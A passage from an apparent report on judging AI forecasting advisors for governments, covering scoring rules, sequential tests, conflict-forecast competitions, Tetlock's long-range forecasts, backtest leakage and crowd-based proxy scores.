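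In one simulation, a perfect forecaster predicted the true average around which each outcome varied, and an "extremist" always predicted 2.5 more than that. Over all 10,000 cases, the perfect forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. But on roughly the largest 5% of outcomes, the extremist's error was lower, at 1.61 against 2.12.

The same thing happens with wars. Suppose the true chance is 3% a year and an alarmist always says 90%. Over all years, the alarmist's expected Brier score is 0.79, against 0.03 for an advisor that says 3%. In years with a war, the alarmist scores 0.01 and the accurate advisor 0.94. Developers who expect an inquiry only after an attack can therefore gain from building an advisor that exaggerates. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma (2023)* makes the same point about forecasters in general, who can gain from exaggerating because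 nobody checks false alarms.

A government can avoid the trap by choosing cases according to the forecasts instead of the outcomes. It could examine every case in which either advisor put the chance of war above 5%, including crises that ended without war. It could also ask for the probability of more than 100 deaths, more than 1,000 and so on, and give the higher thresholds extra weight, which would emphasise severe outcomes without discarding the others. Lerch and colleagues recommend weighted scores of this kind. They also point out that the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, favours the ordinary unweighted log score for detecting a difference in skill. Weighting lets the government emphasise the errors it minds most, but it doesn't add evidence.

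### Checking the score as results arrive

No ministry will wait 35 years to look at the scores. But the usual tests are only valid if the ministry fixes the number of questions in advance. If it checks after every result and stops as soon as one advisor seems significantly better, each check is another chance to mistake luck for skill. In a simulation in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), common tests that should give a false alarm 5% of the time did so up to 15% of the time when the user could stop at any point.

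The alternative works like a bet. An evaluator starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the claim that advisor A is at least as good as advisor B. If A gives an event 30% and B gives it 50%, their expected Brier scores are equal when the true probability is 40%, halfway between. The bet multiplies the money by 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, if the event happens and by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83, if it doesn't. At a true probability of 40% the bet is fair, and at anything lower, where A is better, it loses money on average.

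The ministry carries the money over from question to question. If A is at least as good throughout, the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20, the same limit that applies to an unskilled trader at fair prices. So the ministry can check the total at any time and reject A's claim as soon as it reaches 20. Statisticians call this running total an e-value.

Tests that can be stopped early need more data than the usual tests to detect the same difference. In Henzi and Ziegel's study of rain forecasts, though, both kinds of test led to the same conclusions.

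The wait is even longer for rare wars. In a bet against the 1% advisor, each war multiplies the money by 1.5 and each peaceful year multiplies it by about 0.99. If 3% is right, the natural logarithm of the money grows by an average of 0.0022 per pair-year, so it takes about 1,350 pair-years for the money to reach 20 times its starting value. The earlier figure of 228 assumed that one of the advisors was exactly right. The bet takes longer because it doesn't assume this and has to distinguish 3% from 2%, the rate at which the two advisors' Brier scores tie.

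Rejecting the claim that A was at least as good as B every time shows only that B was better at some point. A ministry choosing an advisor will usually care more about the average difference. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) give a range for this average that stays valid however often somebody checks it. They applied their method to baseball forecasts and found that Las Vegas bookmakers had outperformed the website FiveThirtyEight.

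*Sequential model confidence sets* (2024) extends the comparison to more than two forecasters. A ministry with only one advisor could use the methods in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021), which test whether a single forecaster is well calibrated.

### Conflict forecasts against simple baselines

The closest thing to a large public test of war forecasting comes from VIEWS, an early-warning project of researchers in Oslo and Uppsala. In its first competition, teams predicted changes in the number of people killed in armed conflicts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of their models did worse than a forecast of no change.

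The second competition had 24 entries from 13 teams. Using data up to April 2024, the teams forecast how many people would die each month from July 2024 to June 2025 in conflicts involving a state. One part of the competition covered countries, and the other divided Africa and the Middle East into squares about 55 km across, where 99% of the monthly counts are zero. The organisers asked for a range of possible death tolls with each forecast, because the most likely number before a war breaks out is usually zero, and a government needs to know if there is a small chance of thousands of deaths.

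The main score applies the Brier score to every question of the form "will deaths exceed x?" and adds up the results. The baselines were simple. One forecasts zero deaths everywhere. Another, called Conflictology, treats the death tolls from twelve recent months as twelve equally likely outcomes. PRIO, the Oslo institute behind the challenge, reported in February 2025 that Conflictology was leading in both parts of the challenge, eight months into the forecast period.

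A team from the Bundeswehr University in Munich later came first among the entries for the small squares. The team also ran its models on six past years, using only data up to October of the year before each one (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025, *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*). Lower scores are better.

| Year | Munich model | Zero everywhere | Conflictology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0.130 | 0.144 | 0.192 |
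| 2019 | 0.101 | 0.115 | 0.118 |
| 2020 | 0.118 | 0.132 | 0.128 |
| 2021 | 0.925 | 0.940 | 0.930 |
| 2022 | 1.127 | 1.138 | 1.142 |
| 2023 | 0.215 | 0.224 | 0.524 |

The Munich model beat both baselines every year, but its own score was about eleven times as high in 2022 as in 2019. The score rose because more people had died, not because the forecasting had become eleven times worse. The correlation between the model's yearly score and the death toll was 0.99998, and the model's lead over the all-zero forecast stayed between 0.009 and 0.015 throughout. Comparing one advisor's score from 2019 with another's from 2022 would therefore mostly show the difference between the years. Hegre and colleagues asked for forecasts of past years because a single year provides little data and scores vary greatly over time.

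Small leads may understate the model's value. Mittermaier and colleagues concluded from an experiment with simulated data that these leads probably reflect sizable improvements in places with conflict, diluted by the many quiet squares. The model was still better at predicting where people would be killed than when. In one square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, it put the probability of zero deaths above 99%, and then a significant number of people died. A strategic advisor with the same weakness could list the dangerous borders correctly for years without warning of an attack.

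### Why the winner is overrated

Choosing the best performer from a large field is another source of error. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated tournaments with 100 questions and 300 contestants, whose typical errors ranged evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. In two-person matches, a contestant whose typical error was five points smaller won about 75% of the time. But the tournament winner was most often around the 100th most accurate contestant, and the very best never won.

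The best forecasters all give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score. Suppose every event has a true probability of 50%. A perfect forecaster says 50% every time, and the squared errors add up to exactly 25 over 100 questions. Someone who randomly says 40% or 60% on each question will average 26, but has about a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster by luck. Among hundreds of such contestants, a few will be very lucky.

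The effect weakened when Aldous removed the near-perfect forecasters, though the winner was still less likely to be one of the very best than you might expect. The model also assumes that contestants make independent errors. AI advisors probably share many errors, since a lot of them run on the same few models and read the same news, so fewer would win because their errors happened to favor the actual outcomes.

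Even among a few advisors, the top scorer tends to be overrated. Suppose ten advisors differ in true skill with a standard deviation of 0.01 on the Brier score, and luck adds an independent error with the same standard deviation. That is about as much luck as would remain after 225 questions if s is 0.15 for the comparison with the average advisor. Because skill and luck vary equally, we should expect half of any advisor's lead over the average to be luck. The top scorer will appear to lead the average advisor by about 0.022, but its true lead will be about 0.011. With 900 questions, the standard deviation of the luck would halve, and only about a fifth of the apparent lead would be luck.

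Testing on a fresh set of questions removes this bias, as in FutureEval's choice of its bot team. Without a retest, a high rank can mislead, because ranks can change greatly between small sets of questions. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* reports that its author ranked in the top 0.1% on one set of about a dozen questions and around the 60th percentile on another. A ministry should be especially wary of a vendor that tried many versions of its system on the same questions and reported only the best result.

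### When a new model replaces the advisor

All these calculations assume that the advisor stays the same while its record grows, but companies replace their models much faster than records grow. The FutureSearch questions date from September and October 2025, when GPT-5 was the best model in the test. Google released Gemini 3 Pro before the last of them came due. Using research that GPT-5 had gathered in October, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 to GPT-5's 0.149 (lower is better).

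After a year in service and 50 resolved questions, a ministry would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two advisors only if it was at least 0.059. The best and worst of the five model combinations in the full FutureSearch test were 0.045 apart. By the time a government has enough resolved questions to tell a good advisor from a slightly better one, it will usually have stopped using the model that made the forecasts.

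The old record still says something about the new model, but there is a limit. Suppose a ministry compares each advisor with the consensus baseline, with s again at 0.15, and successive versions differ in skill by a standard deviation of 0.02. Even if the ministry knew the old version's skill exactly, that would tell it only as much about the new version as

0.15² / 0.02² ≈ 56

questions that the new version had answered itself. If the old version had answered 100 questions, its record would be worth about 36. A larger change between versions makes the old record worth less, and the ministry may not know in advance how large the change is.

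It would be better to run the old and new versions on the same live questions for a while. Related models probably disagree less, so the gap between their scores varies less from question to question. GPT-5 beat the smaller GPT-5 Mini by only 0.006 on the 1,499 questions but stayed ahead in 99.1% of the random redraws, which implies that the gap had a standard deviation of about 0.10. A ministry could then detect a difference of 0.02 with about 200 questions instead of 440. That would still take four years at 50 questions a year, so running both versions would mainly help detect a new version that was much worse.

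The ministry can also save the documents that the old advisor used for each forecast and give them to the new one, as the FutureSearch team did with GPT-5's research. The new advisor could then answer hundreds of old questions in a day, but it may have learned some of the outcomes in training.

Evidence about the base rate of war carries over more easily from one model to the next, because it doesn't depend on which model made the forecast. If the history of many pairs of states favours a 3% yearly chance of war over 1%, it supports a 3% forecast for those pairs from any advisor. But that history can't show whether a new model would detect the chance rising from 3% to 30% in the weeks before an attack, and the old model will have had very few opportunities to demonstrate that ability.

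## Long-range forecasts that have come due and tests on past events

A ministry can learn how well anyone forecasts 25 years ahead, without waiting until 2051, by checking forecasts that people made decades ago against what happened. It can also run a backtest, in which an AI advisor forecasts past events as if it did not know the outcomes. The old forecasts were made before the outcomes were known, but they are scarce and came from people. A backtest can produce thousands of long-range forecasts from the advisor itself in a day, but it is very hard to ensure that the advisor doesn't already know the outcomes.

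### Why most old forecasts teach little

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, wanted to know how far to trust its own long-range forecasts. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, it describes a search for old forecasts that were made at least ten years ahead and could still be scored. It concluded that it could learn very little from them.

Many old long-range forecasts were too vague to judge. Forecasters in 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" to be in use between 1972 and 1988, without defining "reliable". Others were precise but hard to check. One forecast from 1980 was that 400 cities would pass a million people by 2000, but the two sources of city populations that researchers found had no figures for that year. Forecasters rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can tell their confident mistakes from their hesitant ones. There was usually no simple baseline to show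 how hard the questions had been. Even for the most prominent studies, Open Philanthropy found no sign that the people who ran or funded them ever checked the results, which gave forecasters little reason to be careful. Open Philanthropy also commissioned a new study of at least 400 old forecasts, but had trouble learning from it for some of the same reasons.

A ministry can avoid most of these faults in the forecasts it stores today by saving the exact wording, the probability and a baseline forecast, and by naming the source that will settle each question. The source may still disappear, since nobody knows which statistics governments will publish in 2051.

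### The forecasts of 1988 and 1997

The best exception comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who in 1988 and again in 1997 collected forecasts for up to 25 years ahead. After the last ones came due in 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored both sets in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*.

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997. Both times, they estimated the chance that each of 21 candidates, nearly all of them states, would declare itself a nuclear power and carry out a test explosion within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 they also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a border would move. Four of the participants in 1988 and 11 in 1997 specialized in nuclear weapons, and nine in 1997 specialized in secession or border disputes. The others were well-educated generalists. All of them spent about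 a minute on each country and could answer only in steps of ten percentage points.

Tetlock chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. India and Pakistan became declared nuclear powers in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Borders changed or regions seceded in nine of the 40 cases, including Sudan and Ukraine. The table gives Brier scores, so lower is better.

| Subject and horizon | Share of events that happened | Specialists | Generalists | Always "no change" | Always the base rate |
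|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear, 10 years | 10% | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 12% | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.17 |

The base-rate forecast is harder to beat than it looks because it uses the true share of events that happened, which nobody knew in 1988 or 1997, but both groups beat it at 10 and 25 years. The specialists did clearly better than the generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders at any range.

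More of the border events happened, so these scores don't show whether borders were harder to forecast than nuclear weapons. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues therefore also report the AUC, or area under the curve, in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentators. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen forecast about an event that happened is higher than a randomly chosen forecast about one that didn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing earns 0.5 and perfect sorting earns 1. The AUC measures discrimination but not calibration, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

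The curve shows what happens if a government acts whenever a forecast reaches some threshold. For every possible threshold, it plots the share of real events the government would catch against the share of non-events that would cause a false alarm.

| AUC | 5 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, specialists | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Nuclear, generalists | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Borders, both groups | 0.86 | 0.75 |

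On nuclear weapons, the group that forecast better at short range also forecast better 25 years out, and by a wider margin. This is the best evidence so far that short-range skill can carry over to long range, but it rests on very few events. According to the reply, a government that acted whenever the specialists' five-year forecast reached 30% would have caught 82% of the events, with false alarms in 4% of the other cases. But Pakistan was the only candidate that qualified within five years, so the 82% means that nine of the 11 specialists who forecast it in 1997 gave it at least a 30% chance.

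The 25-year result depends on three countries. The specialists gave India, Pakistan and North Korea average probabilities of 71% to 75%, and the generalists gave them 51% to 54%. Both groups put all three above Iran and Iraq, which they rated the most likely of the states that never tested a weapon. The specialists separated the three from the other states more clearly, putting North Korea 20 points above Iran, while the generalists put it six points above.

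A significance test of the specialists' lead (p < 0.001) treats 126 combinations of candidate, date and horizon as independent. They cover only 23 candidates, so each appears five or six times on average. If results for the same candidate have a correlation of 0.5, the earlier formula for grouped questions reduces the effective sample size from 126 to about 39, and the test statistic falls from 4.5 to 2.5. The lead would probably still be real, but the evidence for it would be much weaker.

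### Easy questions in a quiet period

Tetlock and colleagues concede much of the sceptics' case, describing their method as "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". A forecaster can earn a good score without much insight, for example by knowing that Sweden is less likely than Pakistan to build a nuclear bomb.

In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, one of the three commentaries, Poast credits the forecasters with classifying over 90% of cases correctly. They were only slightly more accurate than someone who always answered "no". On nuclear weapons they were right 94% to 96% of the time, compared with about 92% for always answering "no", and on borders 89% to 90%, compared with about 85%. Their false alarms are more informative. When they gave a nuclear candidate more than a 50% chance, the specialists were wrong 23% of the time and the generalists 45%.

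Expertise helped with forecasts about nuclear programmes but not border changes. Poast's explanation is that nuclear programmes are technical, so somebody who follows Iran's in the news will misjudge how close it is to a weapon, while a border dispute is easier for an outsider to understand. According to Tetlock and colleagues, another commentator, Daniel Treisman, argued that expertise helps most when the causes of an event are regular enough to learn but not so regular that everyone can see them. Border changes have too many different causes to fit that description. If either explanation is right, a ministry should be cautious about treating an advisor's record on one subject as evidence of its skill on another, even when both sets of forecasts cover the same length of time.

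The results also depend on the one history that happened. Tetlock and colleagues rescored the nuclear forecasts as if Iran had built a bomb, and the specialists' advantage grew slightly. When the rescoring treated Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya as having built bombs too, the gap between the groups' Brier scores fell from 0.03 to 0.02.

A nuclear war would have changed much more. In 1997, the nuclear specialists put the chance that somebody would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while everyone else put it at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If somebody had, the specialists would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the others' 0.73. One peaceful period isn't enough to tell whose odds were right, for this or any other rare kind of war. For the next 100 years, the two groups gave almost the same estimates, 40% and 42%, so knowing which group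 was more accurate wouldn't change the forecast much.

Long-range forecasts also require arithmetic that people often get wrong. If the chance of an event is 10% over five years and the risk stays constant, the chance over 25 years is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Most people who started at 10% or more raised their forecasts for later dates by less than a constant risk implies, and the nuclear specialists came closest. An AI advisor can do the calculation, but it still has to judge whether the risk will stay constant.

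Poast's larger objection is to plain yes-or-no questions, because good theories produce conditional forecasts. In 1990, the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, on the assumption that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast calls the forecast "actually quite accurate". That seems too generous, because nobody knows what would have happened if NATO had dissolved. The forecast is no easier to score after 25 years.

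### Does near-term accuracy reveal who is right about the long run?

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. They forecast threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, pandemics and advanced AI, and tried to persuade one another. One purpose was to find out whether people who forecast the near term accurately hold particular views about the distant future. If they do, a government could give those views more weight before the long-range forecasts resolve.

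By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were far more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individuals in both groups did no better than simply predicting no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts. It may have been slightly better than predicting no change, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

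Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and experts gave 24.6%.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the tournament's resolved near-term questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A ministry therefore couldn't use the near-term scores to choose between an advisor who is optimistic about those risks and one who is pessimistic.

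Short-range skill may still be useful at long range. The tournament compared people's short-range accuracy with their opinions about long-range risk, and nobody knows yet which opinions are right. Thirty-eight questions are also too few to measure skill well. If only a quarter of the variation in people's scores came from skill and the rest from luck, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and estimated risk would appear as about 0.15, and a study of 169 people would fail to detect it roughly half the time. More questions resolve in 2030. Until then, the only way to score the longer forecasts is to compare them with other forecasts, as reciprocal scoring does.

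### How a backtest works and how answers leak into it

To run a backtest, an evaluator picks a past date, say 1 January 2022, and collects questions that people could have asked then and that have since resolved. The advisor answers them using only documents from before that date, and the evaluator scores the answers immediately. With a starting date in 1997, the evaluator would get 25-year forecasts in an afternoon.

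All this assumes that the advisor doesn't know what happened after the starting date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes three main ways this assumption fails.

The first problem with tests on past events is that the model's training data may include the outcomes. News up to 2025 includes Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and instructing a model trained on it to pretend otherwise doesn't remove the information. Evaluators usually try to avoid this by asking only about events after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training text is supposed to end, but stated cutoffs are approximate. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, answered that it had no record of a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it correctly gave the date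 as 15 November and the place as San Francisco. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a possible meeting in October. Adding a few months to the stated cutoff is a sensible precaution, but it rules out long-range backtests of current models, because their cutoffs are too recent.

Search results can also reveal what happened after the forecast date. Search engines let users limit results to pages from before a given date, but websites update old pages without changing the date on them, and an old article can appear beside current headlines. Paleka and colleagues searched for the Japanese group Nihon Hidankyo with results limited to January–September 2024, and found a page dated January that mentioned its Nobel Peace Prize, which the committee announced in October. Even correctly dated results can reveal later events, because today's search engine ranks them. A search for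 "wuhan" limited to dates before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only after the pandemic began.

The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose an evaluator in January 2024 collects forecasting questions that have already resolved, and one of them is whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. The answer must be yes, since the question could not have resolved "no" until 2036. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in a 2024 dataset by Danny Halawi and colleagues revealed their answers this way, as did at least 10% in a 2025 dataset by Zhengwei Tao and colleagues. Evaluators can avoid this problem by keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time the questions were collected.

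Questions written afterwards from news reports are worse, because newspapers mostly report events that happened. One question in a dataset of this kind is whether a body will be found in a trash can on a particular block of a street in Detroit. Nobody would have thought to ask that beforehand, so the question itself suggests that the answer is yes. Even simple classifiers could use such clues to answer over 80% of the dataset's yes-or-no questions correctly. An official who writes backtest questions about past crises can easily make the same mistake, because the crises that come to mind are mostly the ones that became wars.

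Paleka and colleagues argue that nobody can tell from the published scores whether earlier studies would have found less skill without these flaws.

### Measuring how much the answers helped

The usual test for leakage is to compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before and after its training cutoff. If the model did much better on the earlier questions, evaluators suspect that it had memorised the answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this test doesn't work. The study tested five leading models, each only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after its cutoff, so none could have memorised an outcome. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of their questions, by up to 0.061 on the Brier score after adjusting for how well human forecasters did.

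Models could score better on the earliest questions without having memorised the answers, because they have the most information about the months just before their cutoff and it is most current for those questions. Legitimate knowledge and memorised answers both decline around the same date, so scores alone can't separate their effects. If a backtest gives a Brier score of 0.10, the model's score without memorised answers could be 0.10 or anything worse, and adding more questions won't narrow the range.

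Zhang and Stadie also work out how much a partial memory helps. Suppose the model's forecast moves some fraction w of the way from its honest forecast towards the true outcome:

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. Squaring it shows that leakage lowers the Brier score by

honest Brier score × w(2 − w)

If an advisor with no knowledge of the outcome would have given an invasion a 20% chance, and the invasion happened, its squared error would be 0.64. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast 30% of the way to the truth, the forecast becomes 44% and the error falls by about half, to 0.31. If the advisor would have said 95% without the memory, there is almost no error to remove. Leakage therefore improves an advisor's score most on events that would have surprised it, including surprise attacks, which a ministry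 would most like to test it on.

To check this, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of the Qwen3.5 model on a large body of text that included made-up news articles about 988 forecasting questions. The text was the same for both copies, except that only one copy's articles gave the outcomes. The two copies did equally well on questions with no articles. One article giving the outcome improved the Brier score by about 0.01, sixteen improved it by about 0.04, and 64 by 0.063. With 64 articles, the improvement was 0.128 on the hardest fifth of questions and 0.010 on the easiest. The formula predicted most of this pattern but overstated the gain on the hardest questions. In a backtest, one stray article per question could create a difference of 0.01 between two advisors, which is small enough that detecting it would take about 1,760 live questions.

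Researchers have proposed two ways to measure leakage in models whose training data nobody outside the company has seen. The first is to check for a sudden jump in scores at the training cutoff. A jump suggests leakage because forecasting skill should change gradually around that date, while memory of outcomes stops there. The second is to compare the model being tested with another that hasn't seen the answers but whose forecasting skill changes over time in the same way. If the tested model's scores change more, the difference is an estimate of leakage, and the evaluator can subtract it from the backtest score.

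Neither method found leakage in most of the leading models, but GPT-5.5 was the exception. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest forecasts with earlier GPT models' real-time forecasts and found a jump of 0.078 at its cutoff (95% interval 0.057 to 0.124).

The methods are not sensitive enough to show that a backtest is free of leakage. They could reliably detect only leakage of about 0.05 or more, and in some comparisons only 0.11, which is larger than the gap between most good advisors. The jump in scores at the cutoff can also overstate leakage. In the experiment with the two copies, the jump was 0.052, but the planted answers had improved the scores by only 0.024 on average. Most of the planted outcomes were "no", so the model had also learned to favor "no", which lowered its scores on later questions and made the earlier ones look better by comparison.

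### Filtering out what the advisor shouldn't know

An evaluator can try to keep leaked facts out of the forecast instead of correcting the score afterwards. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, break a model's written reasoning into separate claims and look up when each one first became public. They then rerun the model with different combinations of claims to estimate how much each claim changed the forecast. The leakage rate is the share of the claims' total influence that came from those not yet public on the starting date.

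The TimeSPEC filter removes claims that are too recent, searches again for older evidence, and makes a final forecast from the claims that pass. The table shows leakage rates on 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs.

| Set-up | Qwen3.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to ignore later events | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Search limited by date | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
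| Search limited by date, plus filter | 1.8% | 1.0% | 0.8% |

Date limits on the search weren't enough to prevent leakage. Zhang and colleagues also tested the models on 827 questions that resolved after every model's cutoff, so the models couldn't have remembered the outcomes. Leakage with date-limited search was still 17% to 19%, and all of it must have come from the search results. The filter cut it to between 3% and 4%.

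How much a model's score falls when later information is filtered out depends on the subject. In one test, Qwen3.5 ranked US shares by their returns over the six months from December 2019, when nobody could have foreseen the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1, it scored 0.724 with date-limited search and 0.613 with the filter. On US Supreme Court decisions, where most of the useful evidence is available beforehand, the filter lowered its score by less than 0.02. The drop for sudden wars is probably closer to the one for share returns.

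Zhang and colleagues present the 0.613 as what an honest analyst could have achieved before the pandemic. That may still be too high, because claims from after the starting date supplied 12% of the influence even with the filter on. A deeper problem is that the filter checks only the claims a model writes down. If a model's training data covers an invasion, the model can select the older facts that turned out to matter, citing the troop movements and leaving out the reassuring speeches. Every claim would then be old enough to pass the filter, even though the selection relied on hindsight.

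### Models that have read only old text

The surest way to stop a model from recalling an outcome is to train it only on text dated no later than the starting date. Zhang and colleagues name three projects that do this: Time Machine GPT (2024), ChronoGPT (2025) and DatedGPT (2026). Each sorts its training text by date and excludes anything after a model's cutoff, so a new starting date requires a new model.

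Models trained only on old text matter most for long horizons, because the other methods work poorly there. The test for a jump in accuracy at the training cutoff only measures leakage close to that date, and a backtest that starts in 1997 includes outcomes from long before any current model's cutoff. Comparison with a second model requires one that hasn't seen those outcomes, so it too must be trained only on old text. That text must be dated correctly, because a 1995 article that was corrected in 2005 can leak later information through training just as it can through search.

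An evaluator could take a model trained only on text from before 1997, ask it Tetlock's questions about Pakistan, North Korea and the borders, and compare its answers with those of the 34 people. But the result would measure that model, not the advisor the ministry uses. A company can't remove 25 years of text from its best model and keep everything else the same, and there is much less machine-readable text from before 1997 to train on. Zhang and Stadie reject retrained models as stand-ins because a model old enough not to have seen the outcomes is too outdated to represent the one under test.

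Such models might still help test whether short-range skill carries over to long-range forecasts. An evaluator could train several models of different sizes on the same old text and score them on questions one year and 25 years ahead. If the models that did best at one year also did best at 25, a ministry would have some reason to trust a live record on short-range questions, though it would be assuming that the pattern holds for much stronger models.

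### The same few wars

Even a clean backtest covers only one history. If it starts in January 2022, an advisor that assumed Russia would invade Ukraine would do well on questions about sanctions, gas prices, refugees and Finland's application to join NATO. Paleka and colleagues point out that this rewards gambling, since an advisor that bets everything on one outcome is more likely to rank first than one that gives honest probabilities. They recommend testing over several separate periods with different starting dates. This is easy for short-range questions, but for 25-year forecasts the periods soon overlap or reach back to a time with very little text.

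Past events also become a weaker test when developers try many versions of an advisor on them. Suppose a company tests its advisor on 12 famous crises and counts how often it correctly says whether fighting followed. An advisor that guesses by tossing a coin has only a 2% chance of getting at least ten right. But if the company tries 40 unskilled versions, and their guesses are independent, there is a 54% chance that at least one of them will do that well. A ministry could guard against this by not telling the company about some of the crises in the test, but the people who design the advisor's searches and instructions would still know how those crises ended. They know which warnings leaders ignored in 1941, 1973 and 2022, and they will naturally build a system that looks for those.

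## Scores that do not wait for the outcome

A ministry can score an advisor on the day it answers by comparing its forecasts with other forecasters' answers or with its own answers to related questions. The questions can still be open, so their outcomes can't have leaked to the advisor. The ministry can also give the advisor an aptitude test. Each of these measures is a proxy for accuracy, and it helps only if advisors that do well on it also forecast well.

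*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reviews research on finding skilled human forecasters. It ranks past accuracy as the best guide to skill, followed by closeness to other people's forecasts. Behaviour while forecasting comes third, including whether a person's probabilities are consistent with each other. Tests of intelligence and thinking style come next, and credentials and subject knowledge come last. The ranking is approximate and describes people rather than AI systems.

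### Scoring against a crowd

The simplest intersubjective score replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a crowd's forecast. If q is the advisor's forecast and c is the crowd's, then

Proxy score = (q − c)²

and lower is better. Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules*, first push the crowd's average away from 50%, because averages of many forecasts tend to be too cautious. If m is the average, they use

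c = m² / (m² + (1 − m)²)

Suppose a panel's average probability for a war between two states before 2040 is 20%. The formula turns this into 5.9%. Without waiting until 2040, evaluators can give an advisor that forecasts 10% a proxy score of 0.002 and one that forecasts 30% a score of 0.058.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that this score is proper only if the crowd forecast is unbiased. That means that for events with a true probability of p, the crowd forecast also averages p. If it varies around p with a variance of v, the advisor's expected score is

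(q − p)² + v

The expected Brier score has the same penalty for being wrong, (q − p)², but with p(1 − p) in place of v. Scoring advisors against an unbiased crowd can therefore work better than scoring them against the outcome, because v is often much smaller than p(1 − p). If an event has a true probability of 25%, its outcome, scored as 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 43 percentage points. If the crowd is typically ten points off, comparing two advisors by the crowd's forecast involves about a quarter as much luck as comparing them by the outcome. The ministry would need roughly a nineteenth as many questions to average the luck out. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* reports that intersubjective scores measured skill more efficiently than outcomes did, both in a simulation and in a study of 894 people.

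Real crowds are somewhat biased, and Witkowski and colleagues used a year of data from the Good Judgment tournament to measure how much that matters. They took 210 pairs of forecasters who had answered at least 60 of the same questions. For each pair, they drew two separate sets of 30 questions and used the outcomes on one set to decide which forecaster was better. The same forecaster came out ahead on the other set 65% of the time under the proxy score and 71% of the time when that set was scored by its outcomes.

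The winner on 30 resolved questions isn't always the better forecaster, so both figures understate how often each method identifies the better one. If each set of questions identifies the better forecaster with probability a, two sets agree with probability a² + (1 − a)². Agreement of 71% implies that a is 82%. By the same reasoning, the proxy score identifies the better forecaster about 73% of the time. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than real outcomes, but it improved more slowly as questions were added, which is to be expected from a measure with little noise and some bias.

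Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, use the Brier score that the crowd would expect a forecaster to get:

c(1 − q)² + (1 − c)q² = (q − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same for everyone who answers the question, so this score ranks advisors as the proxy score does with the same c. Among 175 people who forecast in all five rounds of a study, its correlation with the real Brier score was 0.66. It was better at identifying poor forecasters than at distinguishing between good ones, and its main benefit was to filter out people who made large errors. A ministry choosing between leading AI advisors has probably already rejected the error-prone ones, so it may benefit less from the score.

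A ministry would also have to leave an advisor's own forecast out of the crowd average used to score it. Including it would hardly matter among hundreds of people, but in a panel of five, that forecast would make up one-fifth of the average.

### Paying forecasters to predict one another

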